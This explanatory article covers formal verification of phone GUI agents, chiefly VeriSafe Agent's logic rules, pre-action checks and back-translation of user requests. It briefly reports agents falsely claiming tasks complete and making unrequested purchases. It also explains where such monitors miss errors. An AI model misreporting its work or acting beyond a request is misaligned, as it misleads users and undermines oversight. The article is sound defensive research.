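# Formal verification of whether GUI agents act on user intent

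## What is being checked when a phone agent is verified against its user's intent?

A GUI agent is an AI-driven program that operates apps through their graphical user interface, tapping, typing and scrolling as a person would. Verifying such an agent against its user's intent means checking whether its actions do what the user asked for. Formal verification expresses the request as a specification, a set of exact logical rules, and uses a program to check whether the agent's actions obey them. Engineers have long used such methods on chip designs, cars and other systems where faults are dangerous. Since 2025, researchers have also tried them on phone agents.

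### The agent's loop

A phone agent receives a request in plain words, such as "book a ride to the airport", and then works in a loop. It reads the current screen from a screenshot, from the accessibility tree (the structured description of on-screen elements that Android gives to assistive software), or from both. A language model then proposes one action, such as tapping a button marked "Confirm". The phone carries out the action, the app shows a new screen, and the agent repeats these steps until it reports the task as finished or gives up. The agent operates apps through the screen, as a person would, because most apps give other programs no direct way to control them.

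*Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its agent completed an average of 86.5 per cent of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, a standard test for phone agents, over three trials. Agents sometimes report a task as complete when it is not, and adding a checking step to Coati cut these false claims by about a third.

Such agents are also on sale. Google's Gemini can order food and groceries or find a ride by working through the screens of other companies' apps. Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* lists possible errors: the agent may tap the wrong button, put the wrong quantity in a cart, buy something without permission, or confirm that a task is done when it is not. The journalist Karandeep Singh tested the feature for *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10 like I was* (2026) by asking it to repeat an old coffee order. Le Goff's *Pixel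 10 : Gemini prépare les courses à l'écran* reports that the request was for one coffee, but Gemini added the whole earlier order.

Every tap in that episode may have worked. Ying and colleagues point out that when Android reports success, it has only accepted the operation, so a careful agent also checks whether the screen changed as expected. But a screen can change exactly as the agent expected and still show the wrong basket. Verification against intent checks whether the action's effect fits the user's request.

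### Before or after the action

A post-action check reads the new screen after an action has taken effect, so it has good evidence but can come too late. Suppose a user asks an agent to send 50 euros to a friend, and the agent picks another contact with the same first name. The check spots the wrong surname on the receipt, but the money has already left the account. A message sent to the wrong person is just as hard to take back. *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues from cases like these that a real safeguard has to check an action before it is carried out.

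Google currently relies on the user to check what the agent does. Singh found that Gemini does not make the final payment and instead hands the checkout page back for review. Google says the agent also aims to ask for confirmation before it sends a message or changes a delivery address. Google holds users responsible for the agent's mistakes, including unexpected purchases. These reviews and confirmations are pre-action checks, meaning they happen before an action takes effect, and they depend on how carefully the user reads.

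An automatic pre-action check is harder because it must predict what the action will do. A button marked "Continue" may open a review page in one app and place the order in another, and the screen may not show which will happen. Lee and colleagues call this the forward assessment problem. Predicting the effect of a tap and judging whether that effect serves the user's goal can be at least as difficult as choosing the tap. A checker that relies on prediction may therefore be wrong more often than the agent it supervises.

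Automatic checkers usually rely on reflection, in which a language model judges another model's action without a logical specification. Reflection can happen before or after the action. Coati includes a check before the agent taps a button such as "Submit" or "Pay". A fast model judges whether the screenshot shows every value the task requires, so that the agent does not order two copies when the user wanted three. This adds only about one model call per task and needs no help from the app. However, the judge is the same general type of model as the agent and can misread the same screen in the same way.

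When a model checks every step, its mistakes also accumulate, so a checker that is accurate on single steps may be unreliable on long tasks. If it judges each step correctly 98 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, the probability that it judges every step of a 20-step task correctly is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so this figure is only an illustration.

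A checker can make two kinds of mistake. It raises a false alarm when it flags a correct action or sequence of actions, and it makes a miss when it passes a wrong one. For a payment, a miss is usually worse, because it loses money, while a false alarm wastes some time or leads to an abandoned task. The two rates still have to be read together, because a checker that flagged every action would never miss an error but would stop any agent from finishing a task.

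### Watching one run

Computer scientists can prove that a system obeys its specification on every possible run. Model checking, for example, automatically examines all possible runs of a model of the system. Runtime verification is narrower in scope. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it as checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. A monitor reads the run so far, as a finite sequence of states or actions, and returns a verdict.

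Let L(φ) be the set of runs that a specification φ allows. Runtime verification checks whether one observed run *w* is in that set, *w* ∈ L(φ). Model checking determines whether all the runs R(M) that a model M can produce are in it, R(M) ⊆ L(φ). Model checking is usually much harder, and it requires a model M.

Nobody has such a model for a phone agent. It would have to cover the language model that picks the actions, the app, and the company servers that decide which tables are free or what a ride costs. There is also no specification until the user makes a request. A monitor needs only the specification and a view of what is happening, so it can work on a system whose internals are unknown, as Leucker and Schallhart note. The drawback, according to Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, is limited coverage. A passed check applies only to the current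 run up to that point, and doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave tomorrow or if the user rephrases the request.

A monitor also needs a verdict for runs whose outcome is still undecided. Halfway through a booking, the form may still show tomorrow's date because the agent has not reached that field, so the run has neither satisfied nor violated the request. With only two verdicts, the monitor would have to reject the unfinished run or accept it too early. Leucker and Schallhart therefore use three verdicts: true if every continuation of the run would satisfy the specification, false if none would, and inconclusive otherwise.

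Classical runtime verification detects violations but doesn't intervene, so it cannot protect a payment on its own. A pre-action check has to hold the tap until the monitor has examined the run so far with the expected next state added at the end. Supplying that expected state is the forward assessment problem again.

### VeriSafe Agent and the restaurant request

VeriSafe Agent (VSA) gets the expected state from the app itself. Jungjae Lee and Dongjae Lee of KAIST developed it with colleagues there and at Korea University and Sungkyunkwan University. They released *VeriSafe Agent* (2025) as a preprint in March and presented it in November at MobiCom, a mobile computing conference. To their knowledge, VSA was the first attempt to bring formal verification to GUI agents. Other researchers had already written safety rules for robots in logic, but those rules covered concerns fixed in advance,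 such as where a robot may go. VSA has to produce new rules for each request, in whatever app the request involves.

VSA sits between the agent and the app. A language model translates the request, once, into rules in a small logical language. Developers add code to their app that intercepts a tap and reports how it would change the app's state, and an ordinary program compares the report with the rules. The app carries out the action if it passes; otherwise, the agent receives an explanation and can try something else. VSA is strict only about critical actions, which directly achieve a step the user wants and may be impossible to undo. In slides for the conference talk, Lee and colleagues describe an agent booking a return flight from Seoul to Hong Kong, out on 4 November and back on 9 November. The agent selects 11 November for the return, the verifier reports that the date should be the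 9th, and the agent corrects it before booking.

In their paper, Lee and colleagues explain VSA with a different request, "Reserve restaurant R before 7 PM", with the added instruction to do nothing if no table is free at that time.

This short request tests a checker in several ways. It specifies a restaurant and a limit on the reservation time. It also makes inaction the right outcome in some circumstances. If no table is available within the limit, an agent that books one for 7:30 or tries the restaurant next door has failed. The relevant facts also become available at different times. The app can report the restaurant's name and the chosen time before the agent taps "Reserve", but no one can check whether the reservation went through until the server responds. Lee and colleagues allow for this by letting an app report such results afterwards, so even a system built around pre-action checks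 makes some post-action ones.

### What a trustworthy verdict requires

If VSA approves the tap on "Reserve", the user can rely on that verdict provided that the rules match what the user meant, the reported state matches the app, and the program evaluates the rules correctly. These conditions roughly follow the steps Bartocci and colleagues set out for runtime verification: specify the behaviour, generate a monitor from the specification, and connect the monitor to the running system.

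The rules used to check an agent may not match what the user meant. Bartocci and colleagues distinguish a property, the set of runs someone has in mind, from a specification, the text that describes it, and they warn that a description in an ambiguous language such as English may leave the property unclear. The restaurant request is ambiguous in two places. It gives no day, and Lee and colleagues assume today when they write its rules. "Before 7 PM" could also be a deadline for making the booking, but they apply it to the time of the reservation. Both choices are sensible, but no logical procedure can confirm them, because what the user meant is in the user's head. An outright mistake in translation does more damage. If the time limit is left out of the rules, a table at 9 PM satisfies the remaining rules, and the checker approves it.

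The reported state can be wrong even when the rules are correct. A monitor reads only the values of a few chosen variables, which Leucker and Schallhart describe as the normal situation in runtime verification. If the app reports 18:30 while the booking form holds 19:30, the rule "time is before 19:00" is satisfied and the monitor misses the wrong booking. If the two values are swapped, the monitor raises a false alarm. In VSA, the accuracy of these reports depends on the code that the app's developers wrote to produce them. Reports made before an action are forecasts of what the app is about to do.

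Logic guarantees only that the rules are evaluated correctly. Once the rules and values are fixed, a program checks whether 18:30 is earlier than 19:00 and whether all the conditions for the reservation hold at once. It does this the same way at every step, without relying on a model's judgment. The one exception in VSA is that it compares pieces of text using a learned measure of similarity in meaning, which lets "Jan 01" match "January 1st" but can err.

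VSA's logic establishes that the reported state satisfies the written rules. Whether satisfying those rules means following the user's intent depends on a language model's translation and on developers' code, and how often those are right has to be measured. Lee and colleagues describe VSA as designed to ensure deterministically that an agent's actions strictly align with the user's intent, which is too strong a description of what the logic provides.

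## How can a request and an app's behaviour be written in one logical language?

A program can compare a user's request with an app's behaviour only if both are described with the same names and the same kinds of value. In VeriSafe Agent (VSA), the rules for a request and the reports from the app use the same set of names.

The simplest specification has one rule. For the request "Book tickets to the movie M at 7 pm", Lee and colleagues give this one:

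`MovieInfo(title = "M", time = 7pm) → Book`

The agent may book if the film is M and the showing is at 7 pm. MovieInfo is a state predicate, a named statement about the app that is true or false at a given moment. Its variables are `title` and `time`. Book is an objective, a named step the user wants achieved.

### The grammar

Every specification in VSA's language has the following parts.

| Part | Form | Example |
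|---|---|---|
| Specification | Any number of rules | The three restaurant rules below |
| Rule | Predicates joined by ∧ ("and"), then an arrow, then an objective or the word Done | `MovieInfo(…) → Book` |
| Predicate | A state predicate with its constraints in brackets, or an objective from another rule | `MovieInfo(title = "M")` |
| Constraint | A variable, an operator and a constant | `time < 19:00` |
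| Operator | One of =, ≠, ≃, >, ≥, <, ≤, ⊆, ⊈ | `<` |

Each variable or constant has one of six types: string (text), number, Boolean (true or false), date, time, or enumeration (one value from a fixed list, such as cuisines). The type determines which comparisons make sense. For example, one time can be earlier than another, but two Booleans can only be equal or different.

Six of the operators are the usual signs for equality and order. The other three are ≃ ("roughly equal"), ⊆ ("contained in") and ⊈ ("not contained in"), which Lee and colleagues list without defining. ≃ presumably stands for their comparison of texts by meaning, in which an OpenAI model turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) and VSA computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. VSA treats the texts as equivalent if the cosine is above 0.7, a threshold the researchers chose by experiment.

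A state predicate is true when all its constraints are true, and a rule holds when all its predicates are true. The language has no "or" operator, but several rules can share an objective. If the user would accept either restaurant R or restaurant S, the specification can have one rule for each, both ending in Reserve. The language also has no general "not" operator, so a negative condition has to go inside a constraint, as in `available ≠ True`.

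A constraint can compare a variable only with a constant. "Take the cheaper of the two rides" therefore has no direct translation, because neither price is known when the model writes the rules. A developer could instead declare a Boolean variable that is true when the selected ride is the cheapest on offer. The app would make the comparison, and the rule would only have to require that variable to be true.

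### Horn clauses

VSA's rules are Horn clauses, named after the logician Alfred Horn, who drew attention to them in 1951. A Horn clause of the kind VSA uses has the form

p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ … ∧ pₙ → o

where each letter stands for a statement that is either true or false. It means that if all the statements on the left are true, the one on the right is true as well. There can be any number of conditions but only one conclusion. "If the restaurant is full, join the waiting list or try next door" is not a Horn clause, because its conditions do not settle which of the two conclusions follows.

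Reasoning with such rules is mechanical because each rule has a single conclusion. A program starts from the known facts, finds a rule whose conditions are all among them, and adds that rule's conclusion to the facts. It repeats this until it can add nothing more, and it never has to guess between alternatives. For Horn clauses without quantifiers, the time needed to check a set for consistency grows in proportion to the set's length. No known method is nearly as fast for every formula that mixes "and", "or" and "not" freely. VSA's language is modelled on Prolog and Datalog, two programming languages built from rules of this kind.

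Lee and colleagues wanted a language that could express most requests and app states while remaining concise and intuitive. The obvious alternative was first-order logic, the standard language of mathematical logic, which can express "for every" and "there is some" and allows formulas to nest to any depth. In their conference slides, they acknowledge that it is highly expressive but consider it inefficient for writing specifications and poorly adapted to apps.

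The speed of Horn clauses probably matters less to VSA than how easy they are to write. By the time VSA checks a rule, the app has reported values for the variables, so the check is just a few comparisons, which would be quick in almost any notation. But a language model filling in a checklist has fewer ways to go wrong than one composing nested formulas. A program can also identify the exact item that failed.

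### Three rules for the restaurant

The restaurant request was to reserve a table at R before 7 PM, and to do nothing if the restaurant was not available at that time. Lee and colleagues turn it into three rules. The first is:

**R₁:** `RestaurantInfo(name = "R") ∧ ReserveInfo(date = Today, time < 19:00, available = True) → Reserve`

The agent may make the reservation if the restaurant is R, the date is today, the time is before 19:00, and the restaurant is available.

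**R₂:** `Reserve ∧ ReserveResult(success = True) → Done`

The task is complete once the agent has achieved the Reserve step and the app has reported that the reservation succeeded.

Reserve is the conclusion of R₁ and a condition of R₂, so R₂ cannot hold until R₁ has. A longer request can become a longer chain of rules, in which each objective is a condition for the next, so that VSA can check the task in stages. R₂ also needs the result from the app, because the restaurant's server can reject a booking even when the agent has met every condition for it.

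**R₃:** `RestaurantInfo(name = "R") ∧ ReserveInfo(date = Today, time < 19:00, available ≠ True) → Done`

The task is also complete, without a booking, if the agent has checked restaurant R for a time before 19:00 today and the restaurant is not available. R₃'s conditions differ from R₁'s by one operator. R₂ and R₃ both end in Done, so the task has two acceptable endings.

R₃ is weaker than the instruction it represents. Lee and colleagues read it as covering the case where no reservation is available before 19:00 today. But they also explain that `time` holds the single time the agent has selected, and that the app reports availability after that selection. If the restaurant is full at 18:00 but has a table at 18:30, an agent that tries 18:00 and gives up satisfies R₃, so VSA wrongly counts the task as complete.

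The user's condition is about every time before 19:00. First-order logic can state it directly:

∀t (t < 19:00 → ¬Available(R, Today, t))

In words, for every time t before 19:00, R is not available today at t. VSA's language has no "for every", so the app would have to check this too. Its developer could declare a Boolean variable that is true when the restaurant has no free table at any time before the user's limit, and the rule could test that variable.

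### The app's side

The rules can use only names that the app's developer has declared. A declaration gives a state's name, a description in plain words, and a list of variables with their types. In simplified form, the declaration of RestaurantInfo is:

```
state:        RestaurantInfo
description:  details of the restaurant to be booked
variables:    name (String)
```

The description helps the language model choose the right state when it writes the rules, but the program that evaluates the rules does not need it. Declared states include only what matters for checking a request, which leaves out most of what an app tracks, such as button sizes.

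The developer then has to connect each variable to the running app. Apps contain event handlers, pieces of code that run when someone taps a button or types in a box. The developer attaches VSA's reporting code, called a trigger, to these handlers. For the restaurant app's search button, a simplified trigger is:

```
on a tap of searchButton:
    report RestaurantInfo.name = text in the search box
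    if the check passes, run the original search code
```

The report comes before the original code, so the checker receives the restaurant's name before the search starts. The developer reports `success` in ReserveResult with the same update function, but only after the server has answered.

The shared names connect the user's intent to the app's behaviour. If the agent types "S" into the search box and taps the button, the trigger sets `name` in RestaurantInfo to "S". The user's specification requires `name = "R"`, so the checker evaluates that constraint as false. The developer may have written the trigger long before anyone asked for restaurant R, and the language model didn't need access to the app's code to write the specification.

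A specification can also cover only what the developer has declared. Lee and colleagues mention that a restaurant predicate might have further variables for location and cuisine, which would let a rule require an Italian restaurant in a given district. If the developer has declared nothing about seating, "a table by the window" cannot become a constraint, even if the language model interprets the phrase correctly.

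Lee and colleagues estimate that developers would write 5 to 10 lines of code per state, but elsewhere in the same paper they estimate about 10 lines per app. The two estimates are consistent only for apps with one or two states. The restaurant example alone uses three, which would take 15 to 30 lines at the per-state rate. They also argue that the work will feel familiar to developers, because common app-building tools such as React Native and Android's Jetpack Compose already encourage them to define an app's state and how it changes.

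### What the arrow means

Under the ordinary rules of logic, R₁ would not prevent a bad booking. If C stands for all the conditions of R₁, the statement "C → Reserve" is false only when C is true and Reserve does not happen. If the agent books a table for 21:00, C is false, so the statement counts as true.

VSA enforces the converse, "Reserve → C", which allows the agent to reserve only if the conditions hold. The slides by Lee and colleagues describe a rule as a permission, with the verifier permitting the action if the app's state satisfies the predicates.

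| Conditions of R₁ | Agent reserves? | C → Reserve | Reserve → C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Yes | True | True |
| Hold | No | False | True |
| Do not hold | Yes | True | **False** |
| Do not hold | No | True | True |

In the second row, the agent has found a suitable table but has not yet booked it. The literal reading counts this pause as an error, while the converse allows it. The third row is the booking for 21:00, which only the converse rules out.

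When several rules share an objective, the converse has to apply to them as a group. Suppose the user would accept R or S, and the specification has a rule for each. Enforcing the converse of each rule separately would require the restaurant to be R and S at once, so the agent could never book. The sensible reading is

Reserve → (C₁ ∨ C₂)

where ∨ means "or", and C₁ and C₂ are the conditions of the two rules. VSA then refuses the reservation unless the conditions of at least one rule hold. Logic programmers call a similar reading the completion of a program. It treats the listed rules as the only ways to reach a conclusion.

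For rules that end in Done, VSA also uses the arrow in its written direction, so it counts the task as complete as soon as the conditions of R₂ or R₃ hold. R₁ permits a booking without requiring one, so an agent that found a free table and then stopped would not violate R₁. It would still fail the task, because the conditions of neither Done rule would hold.

### Values the app has not reported

At the start of a task the app has reported nothing, and VSA gives every variable the value "undefined". Any constraint on an undefined variable is false, whatever its operator. In the restaurant example, with today as the date, the values develop like this:

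| Moment | `name` | `time` | `available` | R₁'s conditions hold? | R₃'s conditions hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task starts | undefined | undefined | undefined | No | No |
| The agent searches for R | "R" | undefined | undefined | No | No |
| The agent selects 18:00 today | "R" | 18:00 | undefined | No | No |
| The app reports that R is available | "R" | 18:00 | True | Yes | No |
| Or the app reports that R is unavailable | "R" | 18:00 | False | No | Yes |

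In the third row, `available = True` and `available ≠ True` are both false. This is possible because, in VSA's language, `available ≠ True` means that the app has reported a value other than True. It is therefore not the exact negation of `available = True`; in ordinary logic, a statement and its negation cannot both be false.

Undefined values protect the "do nothing" part of the request. Many databases and logic programs make the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not known to be true as false. Under that assumption, R₃ would hold as soon as the agent selected 18:00, and VSA would count the task as complete before the app had reported whether the restaurant was available. With undefined values, the agent has to wait for that report before booking or giving up.

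The drawback is that a constraint in VSA is false both when a value is known to be wrong and when it is not yet known. There is no third value like the "inconclusive" verdict of runtime verification. Refusing in both cases is safer for a payment or a booking, but it can block a correct action if the app never reports the value. Suppose the user does not want to sit on the terrace, and the rule includes `seating ≠ Terrace`. The app defaults to an indoor table, but its trigger reports the seating only when someone changes it. If the agent correctly keeps the default, the seating is never reported, so the constraint stays false and VSA refuses a correct booking.

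### How detailed the predicates should be

Developers also decide how finely their predicates describe the app's behaviour. Lee and colleagues warn that very fine-grained predicates lead to overly detailed specifications and more false alarms, while coarse ones leave loopholes that cause misses.

They illustrate the first problem with a shipping address in a shopping app. An agent enters the street, the city and the postal code one at a time to prepare for the step that matters, submitting the whole address. Suppose the agent has to replace the user's old address, which is still in the form. After the first entry, the form has the new street and the old city. A check at that moment finds a mismatch, even though the agent is doing what it should.

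A developer could avoid these alarms by declaring a single state, AddressInfo, with one Boolean variable, `submitted`. The check would then run only at the end, but it would pass any address, including the old one. A state with variables for only the street and city would be better, but the check could still miss a wrong postal code.

In the example, the developer chooses both which details the state records and when the app reports them. The loopholes arise because the state records too few details, and reporting too early causes the alarms during typing. The developer can avoid both problems by declaring a variable for each part of the address and having the app report them together when the agent taps "Submit". VSA then compares the complete address with the user's request before the app accepts it.

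Even when the timing is right, recording more detail can cause false alarms, because the language model may constrain each extra variable in ways the user never asked for. If AddressInfo also had a variable for a delivery note, the model might write a rule requiring a particular note when the user had no preference, and VSA would then block a correct address because the note didn't match.

Lee and colleagues advise developers to start with fine-grained predicates and then adjust them to reduce false alarms, because misses can do more harm. Developers can also notice a false alarm when the agent gets stuck on a correct action, but they may not discover a miss until, for example, a parcel goes to the wrong address. The researchers did not test how error rates change with the level of detail. The right level depends on how people use the app, so each developer has to find it separately.

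## Can the translation from plain words into rules be trusted?

VSA checks every step of a task against rules that a language model wrote before the first tap, so a mistake in those rules lasts for the whole task. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a single incorrect predicate could halt a task, although they did not see this in their tests. An agent checked by reflection can typically recover from a misleading judgment within one to three actions.

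### The intent encoder

In Lee and colleagues' VSA, a component called the intent encoder writes the rules. It gives a language model (GPT-4o in their prototype) the user's request and the list of states the app's developer has declared. The model drafts a specification using those states. An ordinary program then checks the draft's syntax and types, and returns any error to the model with an explanation so it can try again.

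The conference slides by Lee and colleagues illustrate this with the request for a return flight from Seoul to Hong Kong. One faulty draft joins two predicates with `&&`, the "and" sign in many programming languages, where VSA's grammar requires ∧. Another reads `Ticket(from = Nov. 4th) ∧ Ticket(to = Nov. 9th)`. Its grammar is correct, but the model has put dates in `from` and `to`, which are text variables for city names. A program can find both errors without any information about flights.

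The same program would accept `Ticket(from = "Hong Kong", to = "Seoul")`, which has the right grammar and types but sends the user the wrong way. It would also accept a draft without a return date, because a specification doesn't have to mention every variable.

VSA looks for errors of meaning by translating the draft back. A second model, the decoder, turns the rules into plain words, and a third, the checker, compares the result with the original request. If they differ, the checker identifies the cause and the encoder revises the draft. The slides summarise the test as an equation:

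Decode(Encode("User Intent")) = "User Intent"

Lee and colleagues say VSA makes one model query per task, but drafting, decoding and comparing take at least three queries. All of them happen before the agent starts, so a longer task does not require more of them.

### What back-translation catches

Back-translation is good at catching dropped and altered conditions. If the draft for the restaurant request lacks `time < 19:00`, the decoder produces something like "Reserve a table at R today", and the checker can detect the missing time limit. If the draft has `time > 19:00`, the decoded text contains "after 7 PM". The reversed flight would show up in the same way.

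The check works badly when the models share a misreading. Suppose a user asks on a Wednesday for a table "next Friday", meaning Friday of the following week. The encoder picks the Friday two days away, and the decoder reports that date. If the checker makes the same mistake, it accepts the draft. Lee and colleagues name GPT-4o as the encoder's model and mention no other for the decoder or checker. If one model is used for all three, shared misreadings are more likely than with three unrelated models.

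The checker also has to accept some assumptions the user did not state, such as that the restaurant request means today. A checker lenient enough to do this would also accept some wrong assumptions.

Back-translation cannot supply a condition that the user never mentioned. If someone wants a table for four but forgets to say so, the specification will have no party size, and its back-translation will still match the request. VSA will then approve a booking for the app's default party of two. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which applies rules written in the logic language Datalog to AI agents, states more generally that enforcing rules cannot recover a required condition they omit.

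The decoder can also make mistakes. *LGMT* (2026) describes a tool that tests how well language models reason by altering logical formulas and the sentences that express them. The tool has a model rewrite only the altered statements, because a model that rewrites a whole problem may change the meaning of parts that should stay the same. A separate judge model then compares each altered formula directly with its sentence. In VSA, a decoder's mistake could make a correct specification look wrong and lead the encoder to change it.

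*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* uses a simpler method to look for dropped conditions, a coverage check of whether each requirement in the original text has at least one rule. *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of reasoning problems in Chinese, uses a stricter version. It divides the text into exact stretches of characters and requires every substantive claim either to be linked to part of the formal version or to come with a reason for leaving it out. For the restaurant request, the words "before 7 PM" would have to be linked to a constraint. But as *HyperLogic* acknowledges, the link shows only that a constraint exists, so the words could be linked to `time > 19:00` and still pass.

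### One sentence, two specifications

Some requests have more than one correct translation. Take "Book a table at R or at S before 7 PM". The time limit may apply to both restaurants or only to S, perhaps because the user knows that S gets crowded. Leaving out the date and availability, the first reading is:

```
RestaurantInfo(name = "R") ∧ ReserveInfo(time < 19:00) → Reserve
RestaurantInfo(name = "S") ∧ ReserveInfo(time < 19:00) → Reserve
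```

The second reading drops the limit for R:

```
RestaurantInfo(name = "R") → Reserve
RestaurantInfo(name = "S") ∧ ReserveInfo(time < 19:00) → Reserve
```

The two specifications agree on most bookings and disagree on one kind.

| Booking | Limit applies to both | Limit applies to S only |
|---|---|---|
| R at 18:30 | Allowed | Allowed |
| R at 20:00 | **Blocked** | **Allowed** |
| S at 18:30 | Allowed | Allowed |
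| S at 20:00 | Blocked | Blocked |

A decoder could turn either specification back into the user's exact sentence. The checker would find a perfect match both times, so VSA's equation would hold for both specifications, even though one allows a table at R at 20:00 and the other forbids it. A more careful decoder might write "at R at any time, or at S before 7 PM". That is still a fair reading of the request, so the checker would have no good reason to reject it.

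*FOL-Proof* (2026) takes this into account by giving each sentence N a set of admissible interpretations, M(N). It certifies a model's formula φ only if φ is logically equivalent to at least one of them:

∃I ∈ M(N) : φ ≡ I

*FOL-Proof* derives the interpretations with a computational grammar of English, independently of the model that wrote the formula. This removes the main weakness of back-translation, because the grammar has no particular tendency to repeat the model's misreadings. But the certificate depends on the grammar producing only admissible interpretations, and it shows that the formula matches a possible reading of the sentence, not necessarily the one the user meant. If the grammar produced both readings, the specifications for R and S would both pass.

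*Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended for machines with timed or safety-critical tasks. The method keeps several grammatical analyses of an instruction instead of choosing one, builds a formula from each, merges duplicates and gives every remaining formula a plausibility score. For the restaurant sentence, an approach like this could produce both specifications and show that there is a choice to make.

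### Past translations and repeated votes

VSA has two further ways to improve a translation, and neither involves the user. The first is to save specifications that have worked, because Lee and colleagues found that the encoder sometimes invents things when it has to choose from a very large number of declared states. Different requests to the same app often share rules, so when a new request arrives, VSA retrieves predicates from earlier specifications and gives them priority.

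Lee and colleagues tested VSA without the store ("cold") and with it ("warm"). The warm variant assumes that the store already has a list of candidate predicates for the request, and they treat building the store as outside the scope of their paper. The warm results therefore show how well VSA does when someone has already narrowed down the right predicates, which may be better than it would do after a few weeks of ordinary use.

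In the prototype, only tasks that the cold variant has completed can enter the store. Lee and colleagues suggest filling it faster by asking users whether a task succeeded. Users would then be confirming the outcome but not the rules. If a specification omits the time limit and the agent happens to book 18:30, the user will say the task succeeded. VSA would then save a faulty specification, and later translations could copy the omission.

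The second method is majority voting. The encoder may write different rules each time it receives the same request, so VSA can repeat the whole verification and take the most common verdict. Suppose each run gives the right verdict with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that most of five runs are right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Suppose a model translates a request into rules five times independently, and each translation has probability p of being correct. If p is 0.8, the majority will be correct about 94 per cent of the time. If p is 0.3, because the model usually misreads the request, the majority will be correct only about 16 per cent of the time. Voting therefore removes occasional slips but makes a habitual misreading more likely to be chosen.

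Lee and colleagues tried voting on their Challenge set, 50 test cases built from their hardest requests. It raised accuracy to 48 out of 50 for the cold variant and 50 out of 50 for the warm one. Reflection improved much less. The researchers say this is because a model judging an action directly tends to give the same answer each time, while a formula with many predicates leaves more room for random variation, which voting can cancel out.

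Those results are strong, but the test was small. Even 50 correct verdicts out of 50 are consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Each extra vote also needs a new translation, which adds delay and cost.

The votes were also on verdicts, and a verdict can be right even when the formula is wrong. For example, a formula that omits the time limit still correctly rejects a booking at the wrong restaurant. The 96 and 100 per cent figures therefore do not measure how often VSA translated a request correctly.

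### How often models get the formula right

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing what AI agents may do. It found that when language models translate plain words into formulas, the formulas are usually well-formed but often fail to capture the intended meaning, so a verifier's approval can give false assurance.

The numbers come from a few studies of quite different material. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) asked five experts for sentences that would be hard to translate into linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) had models describe planning problems, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, in a language called PDDL. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma,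 Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o alone with its own method, REQ2LTL, at translating 112 requirements for two spacecraft systems into LTL.

| Study | Translator | Valid syntax | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosler and colleagues, 36 sentences | Codex, first attempt | not given | 44.4% |
| Zuo and colleagues, planning problems | GPT-4o | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| Ma and colleagues, 112 requirements | GPT-4o alone | 89.3% | 43.8% |
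| Ma and colleagues, 112 requirements | REQ2LTL with GPT-4o | 100% | 88.4% |

The lowest figure, 24.8 per cent, is a poor guide to VSA. Zuo and colleagues found that many errors came from models adding object types to planning domains that had none, probably because published examples often include them. VSA's check against the developer's declarations should catch many of these. The planning problems also often list dozens of facts, whereas the restaurant request needs only a few constraints. Even the best model that Zuo and colleagues trained for the task reached only 34.2 per cent. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence "Very Low", partly because it comes from a single benchmark.

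The spacecraft study is more informative because it separates finding the parts of a requirement from putting them together. GPT-4o identified 98.5 per cent of the basic statements but combined them correctly in only 49 of the 112 formulas. One requirement was that, in a certain mode, the system will set its output to one of four navigation computations. In simplified form, with G for "always" and F for "eventually", the model wrote the first of these formulas when the second was correct:

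G(mode → output) 

G(mode → F output)

The first formula requires the output immediately, while the second allows the system time to compute it. Ma and colleagues call such errors silent failures, because the formula is valid and nothing signals that it is wrong.

This gives some reason for optimism about VSA, because its rules are mostly lists of conditions and need little assembly. A request with an exception, such as doing nothing if the restaurant is full, needs more assembly.

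REQ2LTL leaves less of the work of assembling a formula to the model. The model breaks a requirement into a tree of smaller parts, and fixed rules turn the tree into a formula. Correctness fell from 88.4 to 65.2 per cent without the tree, and to 58.9 per cent without the step-by-step procedure for building it. Without the automatic check of the tree's structure, correctness fell only to 84.8 per cent, though the rate of valid syntax fell from 100 to 90.2 per cent. In this study, having the model translate in small steps improved correctness far more than checking the tree's structure did. The check does not include back-translation, so the comparison does not show how much back-translation would add.

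All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but better models will not remove the ambiguity. Cosler and colleagues counted a translation as correct only if it matched what the expert had meant, even when the sentence allowed another reading. A user would apply the same standard, and a model that reads English perfectly could still fail it by choosing a reading the user did not mean.

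### Asking the user

The remaining option is to ask the user to check the translation. In nl2spec, a tool by Cosler and colleagues, a model shows which fragment of a sentence produced which part of the formula. The user can correct a fragment and rerun the translation until the whole formula is acceptable. The tool also queries the model several times, uses the votes to score its confidence in each fragment, and lists the alternatives in a menu. The user can therefore see disagreements that VSA's majority vote would hide. The survey by Dantas and colleagues gives nl2spec's highest accuracy as 86.11 per cent, depending on how ambiguity is resolved. That would be 31 of the 36 sentences, up from 16 at the first attempt.

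*ClarifySTL* (2026) trains a model to recognise vague wording and to tell ambiguous sentences from clear ones, then asks the user about the unclear parts before writing the formula. Ma and colleagues instead draw the model's tree as a diagram for engineers to inspect, and strongly recommend this review for safety-critical requirements. They left this review out of their tests, so their 88.4 per cent result was achieved without human help.

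These tools serve people who write technical requirements. Someone ordering dinner will not edit a formula or study a tree, and if asked to confirm every rule, they would soon start approving them without reading. VSA has no step in which the user approves the specification. However, it already turns its rules into sentences to guide the agent, and an app could also show those sentences to the user.

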